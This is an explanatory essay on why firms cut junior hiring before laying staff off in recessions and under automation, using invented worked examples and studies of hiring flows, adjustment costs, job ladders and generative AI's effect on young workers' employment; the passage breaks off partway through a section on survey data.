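# Why firms cut junior hiring first, and what it costs later: recessions, automation and the training of skilled workers

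## Hiring, attrition and layoffs: how a firm's headcount shrinks

A firm's headcount falls when more people leave than join. Economists call every departure a *separation*, whether the worker quits, retires or is dismissed. A *layoff* is a separation that the employer starts for business reasons, such as having less work. A firm shrinks by *attrition* when it doesn't replace workers who quit or retire. The least selective way to do this is a *hiring freeze*, in which the firm stops recruiting.

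Labour economists often claim that when firms shrink, they cut hiring before they increase layoffs, and that they cut junior hiring most. Junior workers are people in the first years of a career, though studies variously define them by age, years of experience or job title.

The claim that firms cut junior hiring first has two parts, and either could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence and explanation. The first is that firms cut hiring before they lay people off, which depends on what each route costs them, including the cost of dismissing staff. The second is that they cut the hiring of beginners before that of experienced recruits, which depends on who gets the few remaining openings. A firm could freeze recruitment at every level, and beginners would then lose no more than anyone else. Or it could lay off its newest people first under a seniority rule, and beginners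 would then lose most even though the firm had not waited for attrition.

### The arithmetic of headcount

The bookkeeping is the same for every firm:

employment next period = employment this period + hires − separations

Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2011), in *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time*, base their study of American workplaces on the identity that the change in headcount equals hires minus separations, which they split into quits and layoffs. The identity holds for any firm in any year, so it cannot explain why a firm makes a decision, but it does show how large an effect a small decision can have.

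Suppose a firm of 1,000 people loses 150 a year and normally replaces them with 90 juniors and 60 experienced recruits. To shrink to 900 within a year without layoffs, it can hire only 50 people.

| | Normal year | Cut to 900, usual mix of recruits | Cut to 900, experienced recruits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leavers | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Junior recruits | 90 | 30 | 0 |
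| Experienced recruits | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Staff at the end | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

If a firm with a stable headcount loses 15% of its staff each year, it can shrink by 10% in a year without layoffs by cutting hiring by two thirds. The proportional cut in hiring is the intended cut in headcount divided by the yearly rate of leaving. A restaurant chain that loses half its staff every year could therefore shrink by 10% by hiring a fifth fewer people. A ministry that loses 5% a year would need layoffs to shrink that much within the year, because even a complete hiring freeze would reduce its headcount by only 5%.

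If the firm keeps its usual mix of recruits, junior and experienced applicants each lose two thirds of their openings. Managers can instead choose to give all 50 openings to experienced people, which reduces experienced hires from 60 to 50 and junior hires to zero.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, assembled the online résumés of people at about 281,000 American firms. The average firm in their data had 124 employees and lost 5.6 a quarter, or about 18% a year. Juniors made up 55% of staff and 67% of new recruits. They are over-represented among recruits in almost any firm because everyone starting work must first be hired. A hiring freeze spread evenly across job levels therefore still removes more junior openings than juniors' share of the staff would suggest.

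### How far attrition can go

A firm can shrink only so far through attrition. Even if the example firm recruits nobody, it cannot get below 850 in a year without layoffs. Attrition shrinks a firm even less in bad times, when fewer people quit. If only 80 people leave instead of 150, a total hiring freeze brings the firm to 920, and it must lay off 20 people to reach 900. Davis and colleagues found in American data that quit rates drop when the economy is weak, and drop most at workplaces that are already contracting.

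The same authors use a model in which a firm either hires without laying anyone off, lays workers off without hiring, or does neither and shrinks as workers quit. In a mild recession, many firms stop growing and stay roughly the same size, so hiring falls a great deal while layoffs barely change. In a deep recession, many firms need to cut more jobs than quits alone would, so layoffs jump.

Even shrinking workplaces keep hiring to replace some of the people who leave. Davis and colleagues studied how workplaces shrank from 2001 to 2010, using a monthly survey of about 16,000 establishments. Quits outnumbered layoffs at workplaces that shrank by less than 20% in a quarter, and the reverse was true at those that shrank faster. Most contractions were small, even in the worst of the financial crisis. From July 2008 to June 2009, workplaces that shrank by up to 10% in a quarter accounted for 31%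 of private employment, and those that shrank faster accounted for 14%.

The timing also fits. The American hiring rate had been falling since 2006, while layoffs spiked only in late 2008 and early 2009. But this is only one episode, and we can't tell from national totals whether the firms that stopped recruiting in 2006 were the ones that laid people off two years later. Davis and colleagues also cite earlier work on French establishments, which adjusted mainly through hiring even when they were shrinking. They leave open why France differs. The first half of the claim therefore holds best for moderate contractions, since a firm that has to cut a third of its staff within a few months will lay people off.

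Forsythe (2021) finds in *Why Don't Firms Hire Young Workers During Recessions?* that the hiring rate falls faster in recessions for young workers than for more experienced ones. Neither the mix of jobs on offer nor workers' own decisions about seeking work can explain the gap. Forsythe concludes that firms prefer experienced recruits when unemployment is high. Créchet, Cui and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the dataset and reproduced the key results in a replication of the same title.

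The number of young workers at a firm is also unusually sensitive to a hiring freeze, because workers age out of the group. When Meng and Chen (2026) apply the headcount identity to an age group in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they add a term for ageing, since a worker who turns 26 leaves the 22-to-25 band without leaving the job. A firm that stops hiring people under 26 will have no 22-to-25-year-olds four years later, even if it dismisses none of them.

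### General, firm-specific and tacit skill

When a worker leaves, or a firm doesn't hire a beginner, what the firm loses depends on the kind of skill involved. *General* skill is useful to many employers. *Ports of Entry* (Lazear and Oyer, 2002) gives the example of universities. Some are better than others at training assistant professors, but research skills are useful at other universities too, so a university need not keep the people it trains, and another can hire them as associate or full professors. *Firm-specific* skill, such as knowing how the company's billing system fails or which customer needs a phone call before an invoice, is useful only to the present employer and can be acquired only by spending time in the firm.

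According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, cut outside hiring for experienced software-engineering posts by about 13%, while the number of such posts that firms filled internally did not change. This difference suggests that firms value skills specific to their own business.

*Tacit* knowledge, which people pick up beside experienced colleagues and can hardly write down, may be general (a surgeon's touch) or specific (when to distrust one particular machine). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) contrasts it with codified knowledge, the formal kind that can be set down in textbooks and written procedures. New graduates start work with plenty of codified knowledge but very little tacit knowledge.

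An entry-level post is where that gap closes, which means that the post does two jobs at once. It yields output now, and it yields experienced staff later. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, put both into a model of the firm. A junior completes fewer tasks than a senior, but learns by doing them and each year has some chance of qualifying as a senior. The future supply then obeys an identity much like the one for headcount:

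seniors next year = seniors who stay + juniors who stay and have qualified

As an illustration, if 10% of juniors and 10% of seniors leave each year and a fifth of the remaining juniors qualify as seniors, a firm with 450 seniors loses 45 of them a year and needs 250 juniors to replace them. With 125 juniors, it falls 22 or 23 seniors short each year and must hire from outside or do without. A firm that doesn't hire a beginner saves the wage this year, but the resulting lack of a senior doesn't affect its accounts for several years. Who pays for the training is a separate problem, because a junior who has gained general skills can take them to a competitor.

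### Ports of entry

In 1971 the economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore described firms that hire people into certain low-level posts, called *ports of entry*, and fill higher posts by promoting them up a job ladder. They called such a firm, or a plant within it, an *internal labour market*, because administrative rules determine pay and who does which job. Pay at the ports of entry follows the outside market, but custom and comparisons with colleagues count for more in higher posts.

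The ladder also supports training, as Osterman and Burton (2005) explain in *Ports and Ladders*. Experienced workers are willing to teach beginners because the rules keep beginners from competing for their jobs. Trained workers tend to stay because they would have to start again at the bottom at another firm.

It is unclear how many firms fit this pattern. Doeringer and Piore were describing blue-collar work in large and medium-sized firms. Establishments with fewer than 100 employees held more than half of American jobs in 1997, and Osterman and Burton found almost no research on job ladders in small firms. They also cite a well-known study of one bank's personnel records from the 1980s that found clear job ladders but no well-defined ports of entry.

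Lazear and Oyer tested the idea of ports of entry, the junior levels where firms bring in outsiders, with far better data. Their data covered nearly all white-collar staff at firms that made up about 40% of the Swedish labour market in the 1970s and 1980s. Firms had hired 59% of these employees into the bottom two levels, which held only 31% of staff in 1988. In firms with six or seven levels, more than 80% of the people in the top three had been promoted from within. Yet about 15% of those at the very top had come straight from outside, and firms recruited substantial numbers of outsiders at every level. Firms therefore have a strong tendency to hire at junior levels, but a firm that stops doing so can still hire experienced people from elsewhere, at least while other firms keep producing them. Lazear and Oyer doubt that rigid rules explain the pattern. They think a better explanation is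 firm-specific skill or the use of promotions as prizes, which requires some people to start at low levels.

### Temporary slumps and lasting automation

A fall in demand and automation can both lead a firm to freeze junior hiring, but the lasting effects differ. In a temporary slump, the freeze mostly postpones recruitment, because the firm still needs future seniors and will need juniors' output again once sales recover. The delay still hurts people who finish their studies that year. If software permanently takes over the juniors' tasks, a recovery in sales does not bring the jobs back, and the firm has to find other work that lets beginners earn a wage and learn.

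Cuts in junior hiring caused by technology can also be temporary. In Friebel and colleagues' model, a lasting rise in productivity makes firms freeze junior hiring at first, but the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its earlier level. Only a technology that makes juniors learn faster lowers that ratio permanently. Hosseini and Lichtinger show in a model that a firm that finds it costly to change its headcount will cut recruitment now for posts it expects to automate later. If the firm has overestimated the technology, the cut may prove as temporary as one in a recession.

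Employment totals also don't show which of the two is at work. Meng and Chen compared 22-to-24-year-olds with 35-to-44-year-olds in the American industries whose tasks generative AI could most readily do or speed up. Relative to older workers and to other industries, young workers' employment there fell by about 16% between 2021–22 and the end of 2025. It had fallen in the same industries by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. Older workers' employment in these industries shrank in both earlier episodes but did not clearly shrink in the recent one.

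### What the records can show

Much of the disagreement about junior hiring comes down to what each kind of record captures.

Payroll records come closest to tracking a firm's headcount as it changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, which let them measure hiring and separations directly. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees and include ages and base pay. But the sample over-represents larger firms, and job titles are missing for roughly 30% of it. The main sample also includes only firms present throughout the period, so it leaves out start-ups that might be hiring beginners.

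Government records cover far more employers, usually with less detail about the job. The series that Meng and Chen use counts hires and separations by age, industry and state, but not by occupation. Someone who starts and leaves within one quarter counts as both a hire and a separation, and adds nothing to employment. If these short spells are included, separations account for about four fifths of the net outflow behind the recent fall in young workers' relative employment, but if they are excluded, hiring accounts for more than three fifths. Anyone who attributes a decline to hiring therefore has to say whether the hires include these short spells.

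Household surveys represent the whole population but have few respondents in each group once a researcher splits them by age and occupation. In the US Current Population Survey, Meng and Chen estimate a recent relative decline of about 12% when they add up national employment, and about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they weight each combination of occupation, state and month equally. The employer survey that Davis and colleagues use records actual hires and is one of the few sources that separate quits from layoffs, but it does not record workers' ages. Other employer surveys cover plans. In the questionnaire for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), employers state whether AI will raise or lower their hiring over the next two years, separately for entry-level and experienced staff. These answers measure intentions, which can change before employers act on them.

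Résumés record a person's moves between employers and also their promotions, which few other sources show. People often update their profiles late, so Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded their data a second time in April 2026 to capture delayed updates. An algorithm infers each person's seniority from job title, work history and age. Résumés seldom show whether someone quit or lost the job.

Job adverts show what employers want a recruit to do. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) combines 407 million adverts with records of 243 million new hires. But an advert does not always lead to a hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that generative AI may have weakened the link between the two by leading employers to post more jobs that they have little intention of filling.

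## Why firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone

Hiring someone costs money before that person produces anything, and dismissing someone costs money too. Economists call these expenses, which include recruiting, training and severance, *adjustment costs*. Because of them, a firm often does best to keep the same number of staff when business changes a little. They are also the standard explanation for why a firm that starts to worry about sales stops recruiting well before it dismisses anyone.

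### Hire, dismiss or wait

Take an invented worker who costs a firm $60,000 a year, brings in $64,000 and will stay for five years. Ignoring interest, the firm earns a surplus of $20,000 over that time. Recruiting and training someone for the post costs $15,000, and dismissing someone costs $30,000 in severance, legal work and disruption. The firm's best policy is then:

- hire if the expected surplus is more than $15,000
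- dismiss if the expected loss is more than $30,000
- otherwise do neither

Suppose demand weakens and the same work brings in only $61,000 a year, so the expected surplus falls to $5,000. Hiring someone would now lose the firm $10,000, so it stops hiring. Current employees still bring in more than they are paid, and dismissing one would cost the firm $30,000 plus the $5,000 surplus, so it keeps them all.

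| The work brings in, per year | Expected surplus over five years | Gain from hiring | Gain from dismissing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $64,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | −$50,000 | Hire |
| $61,000 | $5,000 | −$10,000 | −$35,000 | Wait |
| $58,000 | −$10,000 | −$25,000 | −$20,000 | Wait |
| $52,000 | −$40,000 | −$55,000 | $10,000 | Dismiss |

Between $54,000 and $63,000 a year, the firm neither hires nor dismisses. Part of this gap would remain even if dismissal were free, because the firm would still stop hiring at $63,000 and start dismissing only at $60,000. The gap would close completely only if recruiting and training were free too.

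The calculation also depends on how long people stay. If the work brings in only $50,000 a year, keeping a worker for five years loses the firm $50,000, so dismissal is cheaper. If the worker will probably quit within a year, the loss is only $10,000, so waiting is cheaper. A shorter stay also discourages hiring. A firm that expects software to take over the job in two years expects a surplus of just $8,000 from a recruit, so it stops hiring before its sales fall.

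### Training that the firm has already paid for

The firm has already spent the $15,000 on its current staff and cannot get it back, but it can still avoid spending it on a recruit. The economist Walter Oi made this argument in 1962, when he described labour as a *quasi-fixed factor*, something between a raw material that a firm buys as needed and a machine that it buys once. *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, quotes his central point that wages pay for a flow of work and make up most of the cost of labour, but firms also incur fixed costs when they take people on, and these are an investment in the workforce.

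Oi's idea helped economists with an older puzzle, which was why output per worker tended to fall in recessions. This is odd if firms shed workers as soon as there is less for them to do. *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept* (Biddle, 2014) traces how economists in the early 1960s came to explain it by *labour hoarding*, in which firms keep underused workers through a slump because hiring, firing and training are all expensive.

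Hoarding workers makes most sense when replacements are hard to find. Employ America's *Recessions are Mostly Driven by Lower Hiring* (2023) quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, saying in December 2022 that many companies wanted to keep their workers after recent difficulties. He expected employers to cut vacancies and hold on to workers, and the American economy then had a period of slow hiring and few layoffs.

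When firms keep idle staff and stop hiring, job seekers find no openings during the slump. They may find none when orders recover either, because these firms can meet the first new orders without recruiting. In the second half of 2009, American output grew again while unemployment kept rising. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2010), in *The Labor Market in the Great Recession*, trace this to unusually fast growth in output per worker, which had also marked the recoveries from the two previous recessions. Keeping idle staff can't fully explain the rise in unemployment, though, because firms had also dismissed millions of people by then.

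### What hiring and dismissal cost in practice

The invented hiring cost is realistic. In *The Costs of Hiring Skilled Workers* (2012), Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker estimated that Swiss firms spent an average of 10 to 17 weeks' wages on hiring a skilled worker. On a salary of $60,000, that comes to between $11,500 and $19,600.

The cost of dismissal varies much more, because it depends on the law. American federal law requires no severance pay, though larger employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In Britain, an employee aged 22 to 40 whose job disappears is entitled to a week's pay for each year of service, up to a cap. Employees with less than two years' service are not entitled to any redundancy pay.

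A dismissal cost of $30,000 may be about right for a long-serving employee in a country with strict rules, but it's far too high for most beginners. Severance that rises with service gives a firm little reason to spare its newest staff. Their main protection is the money the firm has just spent on recruiting and training them.

*Last-in-first-out* rules further expose recent recruits to dismissal. Under Sweden's Employment Protection Act, an employer short of work must generally dismiss the most recent recruits first among people who do similar jobs, although since 2022 it may exempt three employees. Many American union contracts have comparable rules. Some firms follow seniority without any law or contract, and managers widely regard the practice as fair. Following seniority also makes a firm's promise of job security easier to believe. Rewarding long service with rising pay tempts a firm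 to dismiss people once they become expensive, a temptation it avoids by rewarding them with protection from layoffs instead.

Such rules affect when firms lay people off as well as whom they choose. An employer who must dismiss the newest workers loses those whose training costs it has had the least time to recover, and cannot use the layoff to remove its weakest performers. Both are reasons to delay. If layoffs happen anyway, beginners hired before the freeze are dismissed first.

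Strict dismissal law would also help explain why French establishments adjust mainly through hiring even when they shrink, a contrast with American establishments that Davis and colleagues left unexplained. But a comparison of two countries can't establish this, because France and the United States differ in many other ways. Dismissal law also doesn't explain how American firms behave. The Federal Reserve economist Weingarden observed in 2017 that many of them lay people off rarely and in large bursts, and that the explicit fixed costs of layoffs in the flexible American labour market are not necessarily large enough to explain this.

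### The value of waiting

Uncertainty makes firms hold back even when the direct costs are moderate. The firm in the example knew what a worker would bring in. Suppose instead that a recruit is equally likely to produce a surplus of $50,000 or a loss of $10,000, and that the firm will know which in six months. The average is still $20,000, so hiring today gains $5,000 on average after the $15,000 hiring cost.

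The firm gains more on average by waiting six months than by hiring at once. It then hires only if the news is good, and gains $35,000, less perhaps $5,000 for business it missed in the meantime. Half the time it gains $30,000 and half the time nothing, for an average of $15,000. If the two possible outcomes had been $22,000 and $18,000, waiting would have been worth only $1,000 and the firm would have hired at once. The average surplus is the same in both cases, so the wider spread alone is enough to make the firm wait.

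Economists call this the *option value* of waiting. It applies to dismissals too, since a firm that dismisses a trained worker in a bad month may have to pay another $15,000 to replace them when business recovers.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) models firms that face costs when they change their staff or equipment, and estimates those costs from data on American companies. When uncertainty rises, firms in the model need better news before hiring and worse news before dismissing anyone. If uncertainty doubles, wages would have to fall by 25% to leave their hiring decisions unchanged.

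In Bloom's model, a rise in uncertainty makes firms slower both to hire and to dismiss. Employment still falls, because growing demand and departing workers keep most firms close to the point where they would hire and far from the point where they would dismiss. The uncertainty therefore stops many hires but prevents few dismissals, while workers keep leaving without being replaced.

Bloom also looked for the effect in American data from 1962 to 2008, using 17 jumps in stock-market volatility after events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Industrial production fell by about 1% within four months of a jump and began to recover after about seven months, and employment followed a similar path. The estimates control for the level of share prices, because events that unsettle investors usually bring bad news as well. Choi, Furceri and Yoo (2024) compared countries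 and industries that differ in how hard it is to reverse hiring and firing. They found that uncertainty affected the number of people employed more than the hours each person worked, as would be expected if firms wait because of the costs of hiring or dismissing each person.

The model explains hiring pauses that last months better than ones that last years. Half of each jump in uncertainty fades in about two months, and firms then catch up on postponed hiring. The model also assumes that a constant 10% of workers leave each year. Bloom deliberately chose a low figure, but acknowledges that quits would probably fall after a shock, which would make the drop in employment smaller.

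### Why firms don't cut pay instead

A firm could avoid this problem by paying less. In the first example, when the work brings in $61,000 a year, a 4% pay cut would raise the expected surplus to $17,000 and make hiring a recruit worthwhile again.

For *A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants* (1995), Bewley asked employers why they didn't cut pay. He held 334 interviews between 1992 and 1994, mostly in Connecticut and mostly with people in companies, during and just after a recession that hit the region hard. The employers feared that a pay cut would turn staff against the firm. *Work Motivation* (Bewley, 1999) attributes the damage partly to a lower standard of living and partly to insult, because workers take pay as a sign of how much the firm values them.

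The employers in Bewley's study were generally reluctant to cut pay for recruits alone, even though recruits have no earlier salary at the firm to compare it with. These employers thought that new people would resent earning less than colleagues who had joined before them, and that the resentment would spread. In jobs with high turnover and many part-timers, such as fast-food and supermarket work, staff hardly knew one another's pay, and employers did lower it for recruits. Elsewhere, the rigid pay of existing staff also fixes the pay of beginners, so a firm that needs to spend less on recruits has to hire fewer of them.

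Bewley's interviews give only limited support to the idea that firms avoid layoffs to protect morale. Employers said that layoffs hurt morale only temporarily, because the people who suffered most were gone. Those who stayed soon recovered if they believed that no more layoffs were coming. This explains why a firm would choose layoffs over pay cuts. It also gives the firm a reason to delay layoffs and then make them all at once, which fits the rare, large bursts that Weingarden describes.

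The interviews record what employers believed. Bewley found many of these employers through personal contacts and didn't claim that they were a representative sample. He also suspected that they exaggerated the harm done by pay cuts, because the cuts that did take place had mostly gone fairly well, though perhaps only firms that expected success had tried them. Workers may be more willing to accept cuts than their managers think. Davis and Krolikowski (2023), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, surveyed Americans receiving unemployment benefit. Most said they would have accepted a pay cut of 5% to 10% to keep their job, and a third said they would have accepted 25%, but employers had almost never discussed a cut with them. Only 16% thought that a cut would have damaged morale or driven out the best workers. People who have just lost a job may overstate what they would have accepted beforehand.

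### Do hires fall before layoffs rise?

Many firms cut hours before they cut headcount. Rones (1981), in *Response to recession*, noted that American manufacturers traditionally met falling demand by shortening the working week, which made hours a reliable early sign of recession. Elsby and colleagues found the same pattern across the business sector. In each of the six American recessions from 1973 to 2007–09, hours per worker fell faster than employment at first, but employment fell more later. Shorter hours save wages without severance pay or the loss of trained staff.

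Records of hires and layoffs at individual workplaces fit the rule more loosely than the worked example does. Davis and colleagues found that workplaces shrinking quickly often hired at a higher rate than those shrinking slowly, apparently because more of their staff were quitting and some had to be replaced. The $15,000 and $30,000 thresholds also apply to only one kind of post, and a firm has many, so a hospital can dismiss clerks in the same month that it recruits nurses.

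Their results also show that workplaces shrinking at a given rate laid off about the same share of their staff in the mild recession of 2001, the growth year of 2006 and the crisis of 2008–09, except that the fastest-shrinking ones relied more on layoffs in the crisis. National layoffs rose mainly because more workplaces were shrinking fast.

Hiring fell well before layoffs jumped ahead of the 2008–09 crisis, but the national data do not show this pattern in every recession. Around 2001, hiring fell moderately, and layoffs rose moderately but for a long time. In 1990–91, layoffs jumped while hiring declined only mildly, even though the recession was mild. That episode does not fit the rule that firms cut hiring first, but the evidence for it is weaker. The employer survey began only in December 2000, so Davis and colleagues reconstructed the earlier figures from data on how fast workplaces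 grew and shrank.

Economists have argued for decades about a related question, whether unemployment rises mainly because more people become unemployed or because the unemployed take longer to find work. Darby, Haltiwanger and Plant (1986), in *The Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, concluded that the inflow was what mattered. Two decades later, Robert Shimer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data for 1948 to 2004, and Robert Hall, in *Employment Efficiency and Sticky Wages*, wrote that modern American recessions "do not begin with a burst of layoffs".

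Much of this disagreement turned on how to compare the two rates. If *s* is the share of workers who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the rate at which unemployed people leave unemployment, the unemployment rate soon settles close to:

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

When the separation rate *s* is 2.5% and the job-finding rate *f* is 47.5%, unemployment is 5%. Doubling *s* or halving *f* raises it to 9.5%. On an ordinary chart, however, the fall in *f* looks much larger, at about 24 percentage points compared with 2.5 for the rise in *s*. The effect on unemployment depends on the proportional changes, so *The Ins and Outs of Cyclical Unemployment* (Elsby, Michaels and Solon, 2007) redid Shimer's analysis using them.

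An earlier version of *The Ins and Outs of Cyclical Unemployment* (2009) found that the rate of leaving unemployment fell by about 26% to 39% in most recessions, and that the rate of entering it typically rose by about 22% to 49%. Slower exit explained most of the total rise in unemployment, and its share grew as a recession went on. Faster entry contributed substantially in most recessions, though much less in 1990–91 and 2001. New claims for unemployment insurance also surge early in recessions. The published version stresses the inflow of people who had lost their jobs.

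*The Cyclicality of Separation and Job Finding Rates* (Fujita and Ramey, 2009) gives the strongest evidence against the usual order, in which firms stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. It attributes between 40% and 50% of the fluctuations in unemployment to changes in the rate at which people leave jobs for unemployment. That rate moved at the same time as productivity, while the rate at which unemployed people found jobs tended to move later.

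Job loss was a major cause of the rise in unemployment in the 2007–09 recession, and it began early. Hall had suggested that the inflow into unemployment could rise without more layoffs, because people who quit usually have another job to go to in a good year but may end up unemployed in a bad one. If so, a larger inflow would not contradict the rule. Elsby and colleagues tested this explanation in their 2010 paper on the recession. They found that total separations from employers had not risen, but layoffs had replaced quits. About 90% of people who are laid off become unemployed, against fewer than 20% of those who quit.

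Their paper also found that unemployment rises more than average among young people in recessions mainly because they become unemployed at a higher rate. The chance of leaving unemployment fell by similar proportions in every group. A rise in youth unemployment is therefore not enough to show that firms have stopped hiring. It also doesn't show that employers were dismissing young people, because some of those entering unemployment are graduates looking for a first job.

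Unemployment data can't show whether an individual firm stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. A person's chance of finding work falls when employers stop hiring, but it also falls when layoffs add competitors for the same openings. Early in a recession, a builder whose customers have disappeared may dismiss half its staff in the same month that an insurer only stops recruiting. National layoffs then rise early even if every firm stops hiring first, because some firms are hit harder than others.

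### When layoffs come first

The size of the fall in demand matters most. Firms are most likely to stop hiring first when the fall is modest or may soon reverse, when enough workers quit each year to shrink the workforce, and when trained staff would be expensive to dismiss or replace. If demand collapses, the expected loss from keeping a worker can exceed the cost of dismissal within weeks, and the firm goes straight from hiring to layoffs.

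When the pandemic closed restaurants, shops and hotels in the spring of 2020, firms across much of the American economy dismissed workers without first trying to shrink through a hiring freeze. A restaurant, for example, could not have cut its staff fast enough by waiting for waiters to quit. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 11 million layoffs in March, about six times the usual monthly number. Hiring fell far less that month and reached its low in April.

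The layoffs also cost firms unusually little. Nearly four fifths of unemployed Americans in April 2020 said they were on temporary layoff. A firm that expects to recall its staff doesn't write off what it spent on training them, and doesn't expect to pay the full $15,000 again for each post. Emergency unemployment benefits also reduced the harm to workers. In Germany, the state made it cheap to keep workers by paying part of their wages for the hours they did not work, and employers kept many more of them on the payroll.

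A firm may also dismiss people in a mild slump because it wants different staff. Many of the employers Bewley interviewed had used the recession to lay off less productive workers and planned to replace them later. In these layoffs, the worker's own surplus mattered more than the firm's sales.

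## Why the cut falls on beginners more than on experienced recruits

A firm that cuts recruitment tends to give its remaining openings to experienced people. It takes longer to recover what it spends on beginners, so a worse outlook reduces their value to the firm by a larger proportion. A slump also brings in experienced applicants whom the firm would struggle to attract in a good year.

### A beginner as an investment

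Lambert and Schindler express the comparison in two short equations. A senior's yearly surplus is what the person's work brings in, minus the wage. The firm discounts future years at a rate r, much as a lender charges interest, and seniors leave at a rate δS, so:

value of a senior = senior's yearly surplus / (r + δS)

A junior's yearly surplus can be negative, because it also subtracts the time that seniors spend on supervision. Juniors leave at a rate δJ and become seniors at a rate λ:

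value of a junior = (junior's yearly surplus + λ × value of a senior) / (r + λ + δJ)

In an invented example, a senior yields the firm a surplus of $20,000 a year and a junior loses it $10,000. The annual discount rate is 0.05, seniors leave at a rate of 0.10 and juniors at 0.15, and juniors become seniors at a rate of 0.25. A senior is then worth $20,000 divided by 0.15, the sum of the discount and leaving rates, or about $133,000. The prospect of promotion adds a quarter of that, about $33,000, to what a junior yields each year. Subtracting the $10,000 loss leaves about $23,000, and dividing by 0.45, the sum of the discount, leaving and promotion rates, gives a junior's value of about $52,000. At these rates a junior spends two and a half years in the post on average, and five in eight become seniors before they leave.

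The table shows how the two values respond when one thing changes at a time.

| Illustrative change | Value of a senior | Value of a junior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | 52 |
| Surpluses fall for good, to 12 and −15 | 80 (−40%) | 11 (−79%) |
| Only the senior's surplus falls for good, to 12 | 80 (−40%) | 22 (−57%) |
| Surpluses fall to 12 and −15, but for two years on average | 121 (−9%) | 43 (−16%) |
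| Discount rate rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | 100 (−25%) | 30 (−42%) |
| Promotion rate falls from 0.25 to 0.20 | 133 (no change) | 42 (−20%) |

A junior's value to the firm is the gain it expects later minus the loss it takes now. When both surpluses fall permanently, the prospect of promotion adds only 20 a year instead of 33, and the yearly loss grows from 10 to 15, so the junior's value falls from 23 a year to 5.

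If recruiting anyone costs $15,000, the firm in the second row still hires seniors worth $80,000 but no longer hires juniors worth $11,000. The cut is more gradual in Lambert and Schindler's model, because each extra recruit costs more to find than the one before. The number a firm hires from each group is then proportional to that group's value. The firm that normally recruits 90 juniors and 60 seniors would recruit 19 juniors and 36 seniors, cutting the juniors' share of recruits from 60% to 35%.

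The result depends on juniors making a loss at first. If a junior instead brought in a surplus of 10 a year, and both surpluses fell by 40%, the two values would also fall by 40%. A fast-food chain whose recruits cover their wages within days therefore has little reason of this kind to cut beginners first. The result also depends on how long the firm expects the trouble to last. A slump that lasts two years on average reduces a junior's value by only 16%, so the argument is strongest when a firm fears a lasting decline or expects software to take over the work its juniors would later do as seniors.

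Recessions also help juniors in some ways. Fewer people quit, so trained workers stay at the firm longer. If seniors left at a rate of 0.08 instead of 0.10, a senior's value would rise by 15% and a junior's by 22%. Central banks also tend to cut interest rates, though a firm that has trouble borrowing may still discount the future more heavily. Lambert and Schindler designed the equations for a different purpose, to show how remote work could reduce junior hiring by slowing learning and making supervision harder.

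### Waiting for experience

Beginners would lose openings in a slump even if their value to the firm stayed the same. A firm that insists on five years' experience may leave a post empty for months in a good year, but in a bad year several suitable people may apply in the first week. Hiring more experienced people for the same posts when applicants are plentiful is called *cyclical upgrading*, and the economist Melvin Reder described it in 1955. In the classic version, pay is set for the post and doesn't fall in a recession, so the firm gets more skill for the same money.

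*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) models a firm that can hire a less skilled applicant now or keep the post open for a more skilled one. It assumes that skilled people apply at random. If a vacancy attracts an average of *m* skilled applicants per period, the chance that at least one applies in a given period is 1 − e^(−m). That chance is 39% when the average is 0.5 and 86% when it is 2. The firm still has to weigh the cost of an empty post. It is more willing to wait if it is in no hurry, if recruits tend to stay long, and if skill makes a large difference to the job.

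An obvious objection is that beginners could offer to work for less. Forsythe allows for this in a model where each recruit bargains over pay. Beginners still lose out, because every employee brings some costs that don't shrink with output, such as a desk, equipment or health insurance. In the model, a firm rejects beginners when:

c/q ≤ (1 − β) × k × (1 − γ)/γ

*c* is the cost of advertising a vacancy, *q* is the chance that it attracts an experienced applicant, and *k* is the fixed cost of each employee. A beginner produces a fraction γ of what an experienced worker does, and β measures the workers' bargaining power. The left side is the average cost of advertising until an experienced person applies. The right side is the firm's share of the fixed costs it saves by employing one experienced person instead of enough beginners to produce the same amount.

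Suppose a beginner produces 60% as much as an experienced worker, each employee has a fixed cost of $10,000, and β is one half. A firm needs 1.67 beginners to match one experienced worker, so hiring the experienced worker saves about $6,700 in fixed costs, of which the firm keeps half, or about $3,300. Advertising a vacancy costs $1,000. In a good year, one vacancy in five attracts an experienced applicant, so finding one costs an average of $5,000. This is more than the firm's share of the saving, so it hires whoever applies. In a slump, one vacancy in two attracts an experienced applicant, the average cost falls to $2,000, and the firm turns beginners away. If beginners were 90% as productive, the firm's share would be under $600, which is less than the cost of one advert, so it would never reject them.

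### Whom firms hire when unemployment rises

Forsythe found that recessions reduce hiring most among young workers, using the monthly Current Population Survey from January 1994 to September 2016. Forsythe followed people from one month to the next, which gave 16.9 million observations, and counted anyone who started work for a new employer as a hire, whether they had been unemployed, in another job or outside the labour force.

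The survey doesn't record work experience, so Forsythe uses *potential experience*, which is a person's age minus years of education minus six. Young workers are those with up to ten years of potential experience, which includes most university graduates until about age 32. Forsythe measures the business cycle by each state's unemployment rate.

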